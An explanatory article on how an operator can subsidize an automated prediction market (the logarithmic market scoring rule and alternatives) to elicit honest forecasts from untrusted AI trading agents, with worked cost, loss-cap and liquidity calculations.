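# How much subsidy buys honest forecasts from many untrusted AI agents

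## How a subsidized forecasting market works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual contract, or share, pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance of happening expects to profit by buying a share for less than 70 cents or selling one for more, which is why people commonly read the price as a probability. The public exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket have listed hundreds of thousands of these contracts, on topics such as elections, sports and cryptocurrency prices.

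Both people and software now trade on these questions. The American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). Anyone who needs a forecast could therefore post a question, put up some money and let other people's agents do the research. Whoever does this is the operator. The agents are untrusted because the operator cannot verify their goals, competence or owners.

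Suppose an operator whose business depends on a software package asks whether a critical flaw will be reported in it within 90 days. Forty AI agents are willing to trade on the answer, and the operator has vetted none of them.

### Why someone has to pay

An ordinary exchange only matches buyers with sellers, and most questions attract few of either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 210,608 Kalshi contracts up to the end of 2025 and found a median of 47 trades per contract. On Polymarket, the largest 1% of events account for 64% of trading volume, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026). Large orders are hardest to fill on unlikely events. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) looked at active Polymarket markets with one side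 priced below five cents and found that 93% could not fill an order for 100,000 shares on that side at less than twice the midpoint of the quoted prices. Patchy trading in contracts on financial events also gives orders an outsize effect on the price, according to *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026). A question about one software package would probably draw less interest than any of these.

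Thin trading also perpetuates itself, because traders avoid markets with few other traders. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. A trader who posts an offer in a nearly empty market reveals information and has little chance of profiting from it.

Even a large crowd of traders would not trade with each other if all of them were rational. Suppose an agent that has studied the package's source code offers to sell shares at 60 cents. The most likely reason for the offer is that the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. One side's gain is the other side's loss, so the buyer does best to decline. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved more generally that if risk-averse traders start from a position in which no exchange would benefit them all, and then receive private information,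 they can never agree on a trade.

Real exchanges see plenty of speculation. The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, attributes it to irrationality or to people betting to show off their expertise, and he doubts that a new market could count on much more of either. He also describes the case that matters most to an operator with an obscure question, where one person knows something about the event and everyone else knows that they know nothing. An ordinary market cannot obtain that person's information, because nobody will bet against them.

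The operator can solve the no-trade problem by taking the other side of the agents' trades and expecting to lose money, a loss that pays for the forecast. It does this through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone by a fixed formula. Chen and Pennock point out that if the market maker loses money on average, the traders as a group can profit, so the no-trade argument no longer applies.

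### Paying one forecaster for the truth

The market maker's formula comes from an older method of paying a single expert for a forecast. Suppose the operator asks one agent for the probability r that the answer is yes, and promises a payment that depends on r and on the outcome. Paying $100 × r if the answer is yes and $100 × (1 − r) if it is no would reward exaggeration. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 70r + 30(1 − r) dollars, or 30 + 40r, which is highest when it reports r = 1.

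A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which stating one's true probability maximizes expected pay. The logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1952, pays

a + b ln r if the answer is yes, and a + b ln(1 − r) if it is no,

where a is a constant, b is a positive number of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. An agent with true belief p expects

a + b [p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)].

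The derivative of this with respect to r is b [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which equals zero only at r = p. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so r = p is the maximum, and any other report earns the agent less on average. The constant a does not change which report is best. It makes taking part worthwhile, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. With a = b ln 2, a report of 0.50 earns nothing whatever the outcome.

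Other proper rules include the quadratic rule, which weather forecasters call the Brier score. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains that the logarithmic rule differs from the others because its payment depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Proper rules also reward agents for studying the question, since an agent with a sharper belief expects a higher score.

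The proof assumes that an agent maximizes its expected money and has no other interest in the answer. An agent that dislikes risk will report a probability closer to the safe figure of 0.50 than the one it believes.

### From one forecaster to many

With forty agents, the operator would have to pay for forty separate forecasts and then merge them. Merging is harder than it looks. Hanson cites a result from the literature on pooling opinions that a pooled forecast meeting any two of three reasonable-sounding conditions must copy one forecaster outright.

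His alternative, the market scoring rule, lets the agents share a single scoring rule in sequence. The operator posts an opening forecast. Any agent may replace the current forecast with its own at any time. When the question resolves, that is, when someone decides which outcome occurred, the agent receives the score of the forecast it entered and pays the score of the forecast it replaced. With S for the score and r_t for the t-th forecast, the agent's profit is

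S(r_t) − S(r_{t−1}).

An agent cannot change the forecast it replaces, so the second term is fixed for that agent, and it maximizes its profit by maximizing the first term. This is the same problem a single forecaster faces, so the agent again does best by forecasting honestly, which here means making a trade that moves the price to its current belief. An agent that disagrees with the current forecast expects to profit from correcting it, while one that agrees can leave it alone and lose nothing.

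The operator's total cost also stays small. Each agent receives the score of its own forecast and pays the score of the previous one, so the intermediate scores cancel and the operator pays only S(last forecast) − S(opening forecast). Hanson concludes that any number of agents can trade any number of times for the cost of one final report.

An agent owes money if S(r_t) − S(r_{t−1}) is negative, so each agent has to show that it can pay. Hanson's solution is to require a deposit equal to the agent's largest possible loss.

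### The cost function

Few systems ask traders to enter scores. They sell shares, and the two descriptions are equivalent. Let q_i be the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and let C be the total they have paid for them. If outcome i occurs, the holders collect q_i dollars and so have gained q_i − C between them. Chen and Pennock set this equal to the logarithmic score of the current price, b ln p_i, and solve for p_i, which gives exp((q_i − C)/b). The prices of all outcomes must add up to 1, and this condition fixes C:

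C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b)).

The price of a share in outcome i is the rate at which C rises as traders buy it:

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b).

These two formulas define the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. To change the outstanding shares from q to q′, a trader pays C(q′) − C(q). For a sale, this amount is negative, so the trader receives money.

The liquidity parameter b sets how hard the price is to move and how much the operator can lose. For a yes/no question, buying one more share moves the price by about p(1 − p)/b, where p is the current price. At b = $100, a trader must buy about 4 shares to raise the price by one cent from 0.50, and about 11 to raise it by one cent from 0.90. The right b depends on how much the agents' research costs.

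Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, stress that the cost of a trade equals the integral of the price along any path from q to q′. Because of this property, called path independence, an agent pays the same total whether it places an order all at once or in pieces. For a yes/no question, the starting and ending prices alone determine the agent's profit under each outcome.

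In 2008 Chen, Fortnow and colleagues wrote that the LMSR was becoming the de facto standard market maker for prediction markets, and they listed Microsoft among its users. More recently, Gensyn used the same formula for its Delphi markets, where people bet on which AI model will win an evaluation. Galanis chose it for his experiments with AI traders partly because an LMSR trade completes at once. On an ordinary exchange, a trader places an order and waits for someone to accept it, but a language model cannot wait because it acts only when a program calls it. His prompts also list how far various purchases would move the price, so the model doesn't have to calculate this.

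### One trade in full

The operator in the software example opens an LMSR market with b = $100 and no shares outstanding, so yes-shares and no-shares each cost 50 cents. Galanis used the same depth, expressed as 1/b = 0.01. The first agent has examined the package and believes the chance of a critical flaw report is 0.90, so it buys yes-shares until their price reaches 90 cents.

By the price formula, the agent needs to buy 100 × ln(0.90/0.10) = 219.72 shares. C is 100 × ln 2 = $69.31 before the trade and 100 × ln(9 + 1) = $230.26 after it. The agent pays the difference, $160.94, which averages about 73 cents a share.

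If someone reports a critical flaw in time, the shares pay $219.72 and the agent gains $58.78. If nobody does, the shares are worthless and the agent loses $160.94. The scoring rule gives the same figures, since 100 × ln(0.90/0.50) is 58.78 and 100 × ln(0.10/0.50) is −160.94. The purchase price also serves as the deposit, because a buyer can lose no more than it paid.

The agent, which estimates the probability at 0.9, expects a profit of 0.9 × $58.78 − 0.1 × $160.94, or $36.81, from moving the price to 0.90. It would expect less from stopping at 0.80 ($33.14) or continuing to 0.95 ($34.74). Buying in two stages, first to 0.70 for $51.08 and then to 0.90 for $109.86, costs the same $160.94 in total. An agent with only $50 to spend would have to stop just short of 0.70, however high its estimate, so the price may not fully reflect what a well-informed trader with little money knows.

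Now a second agent arrives, believes the chance is 0.60, and buys no-shares until the yes price has fallen to that level.

| | Pays now | Receives | Net if yes | Net if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, 0.50 to 0.90 | $160.94 | 219.72 yes-shares | +$58.78 | −$160.94 |
| Second agent, 0.90 to 0.60 | $40.55 | 179.18 no-shares | −$40.55 | +$138.63 |
| Operator | | | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

The operator gains or loses the same amount as if a single agent had moved the price from 0.50 to 0.60. The operator loses money if the final price is closer to the actual outcome than the opening price was, and makes money if it is further away. The most the operator can lose in this market is $69.31.

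### What "untrusted" covers

Everything so far applies to a risk-neutral trader who cares only about the profit from the current trade. Economists call such a trader myopic, and Galanis notes that it will trade until the price equals its belief. An operator who opens a market to strangers cannot be sure that they fit this description or that their beliefs are useful.

Some agents will be incompetent. A scoring rule gives an agent a reason to reveal its belief, but the belief may still be bad. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test that replays recorded exchange data to trading programs, included an agent running on the small language model GPT-4.1 nano. The agent traded aggressively and lost heavily when the contracts settled. An agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded little. GPT-4.1 nano was weak by the standards of late 2026, but an operator who admits anyone cannot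 keep weak models out.

Other agents will have a stake outside the market. The company that sells the package would like a low forecast, and a firm that sells security audits would like a high one. A manipulator is a trader that is willing to lose money in the market to make the price wrong, because it gains from the wrong price outside the market. Its trades may be unrelated to its beliefs. An agent might also be able to influence the answer by finding and reporting a flaw itself.

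Common ownership is harder to detect. A single owner could secretly run all forty agents in the example, and accounts run this way are called Sybil identities. Data from public exchanges doesn't help much. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues counted more than 3.1 million wallet addresses on Polymarket, but people trade there under pseudonyms, so it is hard to infer the number of owners from the number of addresses.

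Even agents with forty separate and honest owners may run on the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, placed copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in LMSR markets with b = 100 and had them bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions. To express what that does to a crowd, Begin and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth:

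N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. With no correlation, forty agents count as forty. In the forty-agent markets ρ was 0.67, and the formula gives about 1.5. The markets' accuracy fits that figure: forty copies trading together picked the right answer 69.6% of the time, and one copy working alone managed 70.2%. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the correlation, since models that learned from similar text will have absorbed the same mistakes. Pairs of agents running on different models still showed a correlation of about 0.40.

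## Calculating the most the market can cost

The market for the software question opened at 0.50 with b = $100, and the operator could lose at most $69.31. This limit comes from the price formula, which also gives the operator's exact profit or loss for any opening price, closing price and outcome.

Suppose the market opens with share quantities q⁰ and closes with quantities q, and outcome w occurs. The operator owes $1 on each share of w that it sold, which comes to q_w − q⁰_w dollars. It has collected C(q) − C(q⁰). Its loss is what it owes minus what it collected, and the terms can be regrouped by date:

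loss = [q_w − C(q)] − [q⁰_w − C(q⁰)].

The cost function makes q_w − C(q) equal to b ln p_w, so each bracket is b times the logarithm of a price. Therefore

loss = b ln(final price of w / opening price of w).

*LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) builds a market maker on this equation. If the price ends at 0.90, the operator loses $58.78 if the outcome is yes and gains $160.94 if it is no, the reverse of the first agent's result in the earlier example.

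A price cannot exceed 1, so the loss if outcome w occurs cannot exceed b ln(1/opening price of w). This limit is highest for the outcome with the lowest opening price, so the loss cap for the whole market is b ln(1/lowest opening price). If n outcomes open at equal prices, the cap is b ln n, which is $69.31 for a yes/no question with b = $100.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) proves that the operator's loss approaches the cap as traders buy more shares of the winning outcome but stays below it for any finite number. An agent that buys 500 yes-shares in the software market pays $431.36 and pushes the price to 0.993. If the answer is yes, the operator loses $68.64. The operator's possible gain has no such limit. If agents drive the price to 0.99 and nobody reports a flaw, the operator gains $391.20.

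### What the operator pays on average

The cap describes the worst case. For the average, suppose that the closing price is right, so that each outcome occurs with the probability the market gives it. Weighting the loss on each outcome by its closing price gives

expected loss = b Σ p_w ln(p_w / p⁰_w),

where p⁰ is the opening price and p the closing price. The sum is the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Moving from 0.50 to 0.90 is a shift of 0.368 nats, so at b = $100 the operator pays $36.81 on average, which is the profit the first agent expected.

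Closing prices can also be wrong. If the true probability is π, the operator's expected loss is b times the divergence of the opening price from π, minus b times the divergence of the closing price from π. The operator therefore expects to pay only if trading improves on its opening forecast. Suppose agents push the price from 0.50 to 0.90 when the true probability is 0.60. The closing price is further from the truth than the opening price, so the operator expects to gain $29.11, but it could lose more than that by acting on the worse forecast.

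If the operator's opening forecast is right, its expected payment is highest when agents learn the answer for certain. Hanson shows that this maximum is b times the entropy of the opening forecast. For a yes/no question with an opening probability p of yes, the entropy is −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. When p is 0.50, the entropy is ln 2, so the maximum expected payment equals the cap.

Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026), in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*, object that a single cap doesn't show when the loss occurs or at what prices. Their analysis gives part of this information. If the price is right and eventually reaches 0 or 1, the operator's expected remaining loss at any moment is b times the entropy of the current price. When the software market reaches 0.90, the expected remaining loss is $32.51. The move to that price cost the operator $36.81 on average,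 and the two amounts add up to the original $69.31, allowing for rounding.

### Choosing the opening price

If the operator already has a forecast from a model it trusts, it can open the market at that forecast instead of 0.50 by starting the share count at a number other than zero. To open at 0.95, it enters 294.44 yes-shares that nobody owns.

Hanson shows that an operator minimizes its expected payment by opening the market at its own beliefs. If the operator believes 0.95 but opens at 0.50, the first competent agent to arrive moves the price to 0.95 and, by the divergence formula, expects to earn $49.46 for a forecast the operator already had.

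| Opening price of yes | Cap if yes | Cap if no | Average cost if the opening price is right and agents learn the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $69.31 | $69.31 | $69.31 |
| 0.80 | $22.31 | $160.94 | $50.04 |
| 0.95 | $5.13 | $299.57 | $19.85 |

An opening price of 0.95 thus lowers the market's average cost but raises its maximum cost. Compared with 0.50, it saves the operator $64.19 if the answer is yes and costs an extra $230.26 if the answer is no, whatever the closing price. The saving outweighs the extra cost only if the true probability is above about 0.78. If a model assigns 95% to events that happen 70% of the time, using it would therefore make the market more expensive on average than having no model.

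An operator with a fixed budget can open at 0.95 and bring the cap back to $69.31 by reducing b to $23.14. Each share then moves the price more than four times as far, and an agent that corrects a mistake in the opening forecast earns less than a quarter as much. Opening at 0.80 is a reasonable compromise when the operator trusts the direction of a model's forecast more than its confidence.

### What other market makers cost

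The LMSR is one of many formulas that cap the market maker's loss. Chen and Pennock asked whether a better formula could give traders more liquidity for the same cap. They measured liquidity as the number of shares it takes to move the price by a small amount, divided by that amount. They proved that, within a wide class of market makers that treat all outcomes alike, none can be more liquid at every price than another with the same cap.

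In a yes/no market, traders must buy a certain number of shares to move the price from 0.50 to 0.51. The operator sells each share for about 50.5 cents and pays out $1 if the answer is yes, losing about 49.5 cents. The cap on the operator's loss is the sum of these losses over every price from 0.50 up to 1. Extra liquidity at any price adds to that sum, so if the sum is fixed, more liquidity at one price means less at another.

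The market maker based on the quadratic scoring rule has the same liquidity at every price. The operator can lose at most (n − 1)b/n, or $50 for a yes/no question at b = $100. Chen and Pennock proved that this is the least an operator can risk while guaranteeing that much liquidity at every price. At 0.50, the price is as hard to move as in an LMSR with the same b, but the quadratic market costs less because its price is easier to move near 0 and 1. An agent can push it from 0.50 to 1 by buying 200 shares for $150, whereas no finite purchase takes an LMSR price to 1.

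Constant-product market makers, which cryptocurrency exchanges such as Uniswap made popular, start with a fixed sum from the operator. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) explains how they work for yes/no questions. One yes-share and one no-share together always pay $1, so the operator can turn $100 into 100 of each and put them in a pool. An agent that wants yes-shares pays cash, which the program converts into pairs in the same way. The agent's no-shares go into the pool, and the pool releases yes-shares until its number of yes-shares times its number of no-shares is back to 100 × 100. The price of a yes-share, in dollars, is the number of no-shares in the pool divided by the total number of shares in it.

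To move this market from 0.50 to 0.90, an agent pays $200 and receives 266.67 yes-shares, leaving 33.33 in the pool with 300 no-shares. If the answer is yes, the pool is worth $33.33 and the operator has lost $66.67. The pool can never run out of either kind of share, so the operator's loss is capped at the $100 it put in. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) proved that Uniswap's formula is equivalent to a market maker that Chen and Pennock had proposed on other grounds. That market maker is based on a proper scoring rule, so a myopic agent still does best by moving the price to its belief.

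All three market makers in the table have the same cap of $69.31, and the table gives the approximate number of shares that moves each one's price by one cent.

| Market maker | Setting | At 0.50 | At 0.90 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | b = $138.63 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| LMSR | b = $100 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| Constant product | $69.31 in the pool | 2.8 | 12.8 | 33.5 |

The constant-product market is harder to move than the LMSR at prices above about 0.86 and, by symmetry, below about 0.14. It therefore suits questions about rare events, provided the operator can open the market near the right price. But with the plain formula, opening at any price other than 0.5 leaves part of the subsidy outside the pool. Shabashev gives the example of a $100 subsidy and an opening price of 0.33. The pool takes 100 yes-shares but only 50 no-shares, and the operator keeps the other 50 no-shares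 as an unintended bet. Manifold Markets' *Maniswap* describes how the play-money site avoids this by keeping x^p y^(1−p) constant, where x and y are the pool's yes-shares and no-shares and p is the opening price. All the money then goes into the pool, and the operator can lose at most the amount deposited, whatever the opening price.

The differences between the caps grow with the number of outcomes. Suppose the operator asks on which of the 90 days the first flaw report will arrive, with a 91st outcome for no report. At b = $100, the LMSR's cap rises to $451.09, while the quadratic market maker's is $98.90. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the constant-product cap stays at the initial deposit for any number of outcomes, so an operator can add outcomes after trading starts.

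The low cap also makes prices cheaper to move. With $100 in the pool, an agent can raise the price of one of the 91 days from its opening value of 1/91 to 0.50 for $5.07. The same move costs $68.21 in the LMSR, so an operator worried about manipulation may prefer the larger cap.

### Costs outside the cap

The cap covers only the market maker's trading losses. Hanson notes that his calculation leaves out the cost of computing prices, communicating them and carrying out transactions. The operator also has to pay someone to settle the question and cover any sign-up credits it gives new agents.

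Fees reduce the operator's actual loss if it keeps them. *Who Aggregates Information?* notes that a fee adds revenue without adding to what the operator owes, so the cap still holds. An operator that refunds fees to attract agents gives up this reduction, and rebates larger than the fees are a separate expense.

Money tied up until the question resolves also has a cost. *Prediction-Market Seed Capital Recovery from Noise-Dominant Flow* (2026) treats b ln 2 as capital that a platform commits when it launches a yes/no question. Agents also commit money, often more than the platform does. The agent that paid $160.94 for its shares forgoes about $1.59 in interest over 90 days at 4% a year. Shabashev reports that in 2025 Polymarket began paying holders 4% a year on some long-dated political markets, from its own treasury. Such payments grow with the value of the agents' positions, and b does not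 limit them.

The cap also assumes that b stays fixed. An operator might want to change it during trading, for example to spread its expected loss evenly over the 90 days, but an operator who does this carelessly gives money away. Suppose the operator halves b to $50 just after the first agent has paid its $160.94, without changing the share count. The price jumps from 0.90 to 0.988, and the agent can sell everything back for $185.68, a risk-free profit of $24.74. It can do this again whenever the operator repeats the change.

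*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fee that prevents this. The market blends M market makers with different liquidity and shifts their weights as trading proceeds. Each trader pays a fee equal to the most that the latest shift could have lowered the cost function. With this fee, the operator's loss is at most the highest loss cap among the M market makers plus (ln M)/β, where β sets how sharply the blend favors the market maker with the highest cost. For a single 90-day question, a fixed b is simpler and makes the budget easier to check.

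### Many questions at once

The maximum losses of separate markets add up. An operator that asks the same question about 1,000 packages, each in a market with b = $100 and a starting price of 0.50, could lose up to $69,315, but only if agents were nearly certain and right about every package.

Covering combinations of questions can cost much less or much more, depending on how the operator runs the market. Ten packages have 1,024 possible patterns of flawed and unflawed packages. A single LMSR over all of them costs at most 100 × ln 1,024 = $693.15, the same as ten separate yes/no markets, and lets agents bet on any combination. A computer can easily add up 1,024 terms, but fifty packages would have about 10^15 patterns. Chen and colleagues proved that computing LMSR prices for combined outcomes is #P-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

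Giving each combination its own market avoids the computation but means paying for the same information repeatedly. An agent that learns something about one package can profit from it in every market that includes that package. For ten packages, the caps of the separate markets add up to about $355,000.

Moshrefi and colleagues propose a compromise for parlays, which are bets on several events at once. Their market maker keeps a separate book for each combination but starts its prices from the books on smaller combinations, so a trade on one event also updates the prices of parlays that contain it. They replayed recorded Kalshi trades from 83 professional basketball games with b = $10. Offering parlays through independent books lost $174,050 on top of the loss on the single-event markets, while their design earned $31.

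That replay used trades that people had made under a different system, so nobody was trying to exploit the new one. The theoretical worst-case limit, which grows with the square of the number of events, also assumes that traders are informed and report honestly. Some prices in the new system move without anyone paying for the move, and Moshrefi and colleagues warn that a trader might be able to repeat a loop of valid trades and take money from the operator each time. Until someone solves this problem, which they leave open, an operator facing unvetted agents is safer with a single LMSR over a small set of questions.

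## Setting the liquidity parameter so that research pays

A low loss cap isn't worth the savings if it leaves the agents with no reason to study the question. An agent must pay for computing time to research the software package before it knows what it will find, so it will do the research only if it expects to earn the money back in the market.

Suppose the price is p and the research would lead the agent to believe q. The agent then expects to earn b × KL(q‖p) by moving the price, which was $36.81 for the move from 0.50 to 0.90 at b = $100. Before the research it does not know q, so it averages this profit over everything it might find. Let I be the average divergence, which is the information, in nats, that the research adds to the price. Research that costs c pays if b × I is at least c, so the smallest useful liquidity parameter is

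b = c / I.

### What $1 of research requires

Suppose it costs an agent $1 to examine the package, and the examination gives a yes or a no that is right two times in three. The market opens at 0.50. After a yes the agent believes 2/3, and after a no it believes 1/3. Either move adds 0.0566 nats, so b must be at least 1/0.0566, or $17.66, which gives a loss cap of $12.24. At that b, an agent that gets a yes pays $7.16 for shares. It gains $5.08 if the correct answer is yes and loses what it paid if the correct answer is no, for an average gain of $1.

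Suppose the price is 2/3 when a second agent runs its own examination, with errors independent of the first agent's. With probability 5/9, its result agrees with the first and the agent raises the price to 0.80. Otherwise the two results cancel and the agent returns the price to 0.50. On average the agent adds 0.0504 nats, so it needs a b of $19.82. The table below gives the same calculation for eight agents in a row.

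| Agent | Information added (nats) | Smallest b | Loss cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0566 | $17.66 | $12.24 |
| 2nd | 0.0504 | $19.82 | $13.74 |
| 3rd | 0.0454 | $22.00 | $15.25 |
| 4th | 0.0412 | $24.28 | $16.83 |
| 5th | 0.0375 | $26.68 | $18.50 |
| 6th | 0.0342 | $29.23 | $20.26 |
| 7th | 0.0313 | $31.92 | $22.13 |
| 8th | 0.0287 | $34.80 | $24.12 |

An operator that wants all eight agents to do research must set b high enough to make research worthwhile for the eighth, and so overpays the others. With b at $34.80, the first agent expects to receive $1.97 for its $1 of research. The eight agents spend a total of $8, and the operator pays a total of $11.33 on average.

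The required b rises in proportion to the cost of research, so a $5 examination needs five times the b of a $1 examination. The required b is far more sensitive to how accurate the research is. For a first agent that spends $1, b must be $2.72 if the result is right 90% of the time, about $50 if it is right 60% of the time, and about $200 at 55%.

### Why late and duplicate agents earn almost nothing

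The table averages over everything the earlier agents might have found. An agent in a real market can see the price before deciding whether to spend the dollar, and the price determines how much another examination is worth. At 0.94, a result that agrees with the market raises the price only to 0.97, and one that disagrees lowers it to 0.89. The examination adds 0.0127 nats on average, less than a quarter of what it adds at 0.50. Agents therefore stop doing research once the price has moved far enough, and b determines how far that is.

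| b at least | Loss cap | Research stops at a price of | Average number of agents that do research | Operator's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17.66 | $12.24 | 0.67 or 0.33 | 1 | $1.00 |
| $19.82 | $13.74 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 3.6 | $3.82 |
| $27.40 | $18.99 | 0.89 or 0.11 | 7.0 | $9.43 |
| $44.17 | $30.62 | 0.94 or 0.06 | 10.6 | $20.73 |
| $78.53 | $54.43 | 0.97 or 0.03 | 14.1 | $43.77 |

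With b at $20, the market stops at 0.80 or 0.20 and favors the wrong answer one time in five, even though most of the forty agents have not looked at the package. The operator's cost rises quickly with confidence. Raising confidence from 0.80 to 0.89 costs an extra $5.61 on average, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.97 costs an extra $23.04. With b at $100, as in the running example, the market also stops at 0.97, but the operator pays $55.74 on average for about $14 of research.

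A duplicate agent is worse off than a late one. If its examination is certain to give the same result as one already in the price, it adds no information, and no subsidy makes it profitable. If the second agent's errors have a correlation of 0.67 with the first's, as Begin and colleagues measured among copies of one model, its examination adds about 0.0104 nats, and b must be about $97 rather than $19.82 for it to be profitable. Raising b is therefore a poor way to get more information from forty copies of the same agent.

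Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, study how cheaper research affects a whole market. Their traders together already know enough to settle the question, and each can buy a signal before trading. The market can still get stuck at a price that every trader thinks is right given only its own information, unless one of them finds a signal worth buying. They prove that a small fall in the cost of signals can move a market abruptly from possibly failing to succeeding in every equilibrium, whereas a poll of the same traders improves gradually. Doubling all profits changes traders' choices in the same way as halving their costs, so a small rise in b can also cause this abrupt change.

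The result does not fully cover the software question. It guarantees success at low cost for contracts that pay a different amount in each state of the world. A yes/no contract usually pays $1 in many states and nothing in many others. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that failure remains possible for such contracts at any positive cost.

People also do not follow the formula closely. Galanis and Mikhalishchev review several laboratory experiments in which human traders bought more information than they should have, so a market of people may get research from a smaller b than the tables suggest. It is not known whether AI agents overspend too. Galanis gave his AI traders their private information for free, so his experiment does not test whether they would have paid for it.

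### How much cash the agents need

A larger b pays for more research, but it also makes the price harder to move. Raising the yes price from p to q costs

b ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

An agent needs b ln 5 in cash to move the price from 0.50 to 0.90, which is $160.94 at b = $100 but only $44.10 at b = $27.40. An agent that believes the probability is 0.90 but has less cash than this can't move the price all the way to 0.90.

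The markets that Begin and colleagues ran had this feature. Each agent started with $100, equal to b, and spent a share of its wealth equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. An agent with its initial $100 that was 90% confident and found the price at 0.50 would spend $40, which moves the price only to 0.66. Begin and colleagues call this rule a heuristic and don't claim it is the best strategy. Agents kept their winnings over 50 questions, so the accurate ones gained influence.

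An agent with little cash also has less reason to do research. With $2, it can buy at most four shares at 50 cents. If its examination is right two times in three, those shares are worth $2.67 on average, a profit of 67 cents. A larger b only keeps the price from rising as the agent buys, so no value of b makes a $1 examination worthwhile for an agent with less than $3.

*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) proved that in an LMSR market two traders with the same belief move the price exactly as far as one trader with their combined budget, a property it calls budget additivity. Four agents with $40.24 each, who all believe the probability is 0.90, can together move the software market from 0.50 to 0.90. The property also holds across a set of separate LMSR markets, so an operator can compare b with the agents' total cash and ignore how it is divided.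 The agents must share a belief, though, so money held by agents that have not done the research doesn't help.

Another problem is that on questions with three or more outcomes, a trader with a limited budget sometimes does best by moving the prices in a direction other than toward its belief, according to a result by Lance Fortnow and Rahul Sami that Devanur and colleagues cite. A yes/no market avoids this because its price can move only up or down.

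### Three sources of forecast error

Risk aversion, like limited cash, restricts how far agents push the price. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a market of risk-averse traders and splits the gap between the price and the truth into three parts.

Sampling error arises because there are finitely many traders and each has a noisy estimate. Dudík and colleagues define it as the gap between the truth and the price at which the traders would stop trading if they dealt only with each other. If their estimates are independent and right on average, this error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of traders. The operator can change it through b only by paying for better research, which their model leaves out.

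Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one at which the same traders stop when they deal with the market maker. For small b it grows in proportion to b. In a yes/no LMSR that opens at 0.50, the condition for the stopping price works out to

log-odds of the price = Σ t_i θ_i / (b + Σ t_i),

where θ_i is the log-odds of agent i's belief, ln(p/(1 − p)), and t_i is its risk tolerance in dollars, roughly the size of stake it is comfortable with. The formula treats the market maker as one more trader that believes 0.50 and has a risk tolerance of b. Suppose forty agents with a risk tolerance of $10 each all believe 0.90. They stop at 0.89 if b is $20, at 0.85 if it is $100, and at 0.75 if it is $400.

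Convergence error is the gap between the current price and the price at which trading would stop. It instead shrinks as b grows. When b is small, each agent pushes the price most of the way to its own opinion and the next agent pushes it back. The swings die down only as the agents' positions grow large enough to make them cautious. Dudík and colleagues proved that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each trade, and that this factor gets closer to 1 as b falls.

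The theory was checked by simulating ten traders with a risk tolerance of 1 in a market with five outcomes. For small b, the squared price error in the LMSR fell tenfold in about 11.5/b trades, or about 115 trades at b = 0.1 and half as many at b = 0.2. Larger values of b gave more accurate prices when there were few trades, but smaller values did better as the number of trades grew.

An operator with a 90-day question and forty agents may see few trades, which favors a larger b. Dudík and colleagues recommend setting b in proportion to the total cash traders are willing to spend, since this keeps the bias constant as the crowd grows. The traders in their model have fixed opinions, so price swings may be smaller among agents that learn from the price. Their analysis also omits correlated beliefs, such as those of copies of one model.

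The arguments for a large b and a small b conflict only if the agents have little money or little appetite for risk. At b = $27.40, which is enough to pay for $1 examinations until the price reaches 0.89, the forty agents above would stop trading with the price less than two cents below 0.90.

### Market makers that deepen as people trade

Having to choose b before anyone has traded is awkward, because the operator does not yet know how many agents will come. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010), in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, let b grow with trading. They keep the LMSR cost function but replace the constant with

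b(q) = α Σ q_i,

where α is a small positive number and the q_i are the outstanding shares. Suppose α is 0.05 and the market starts with 200 unowned shares on each side. Then b starts at $20. Once agents have bought another 800 shares, it has risen to $60.

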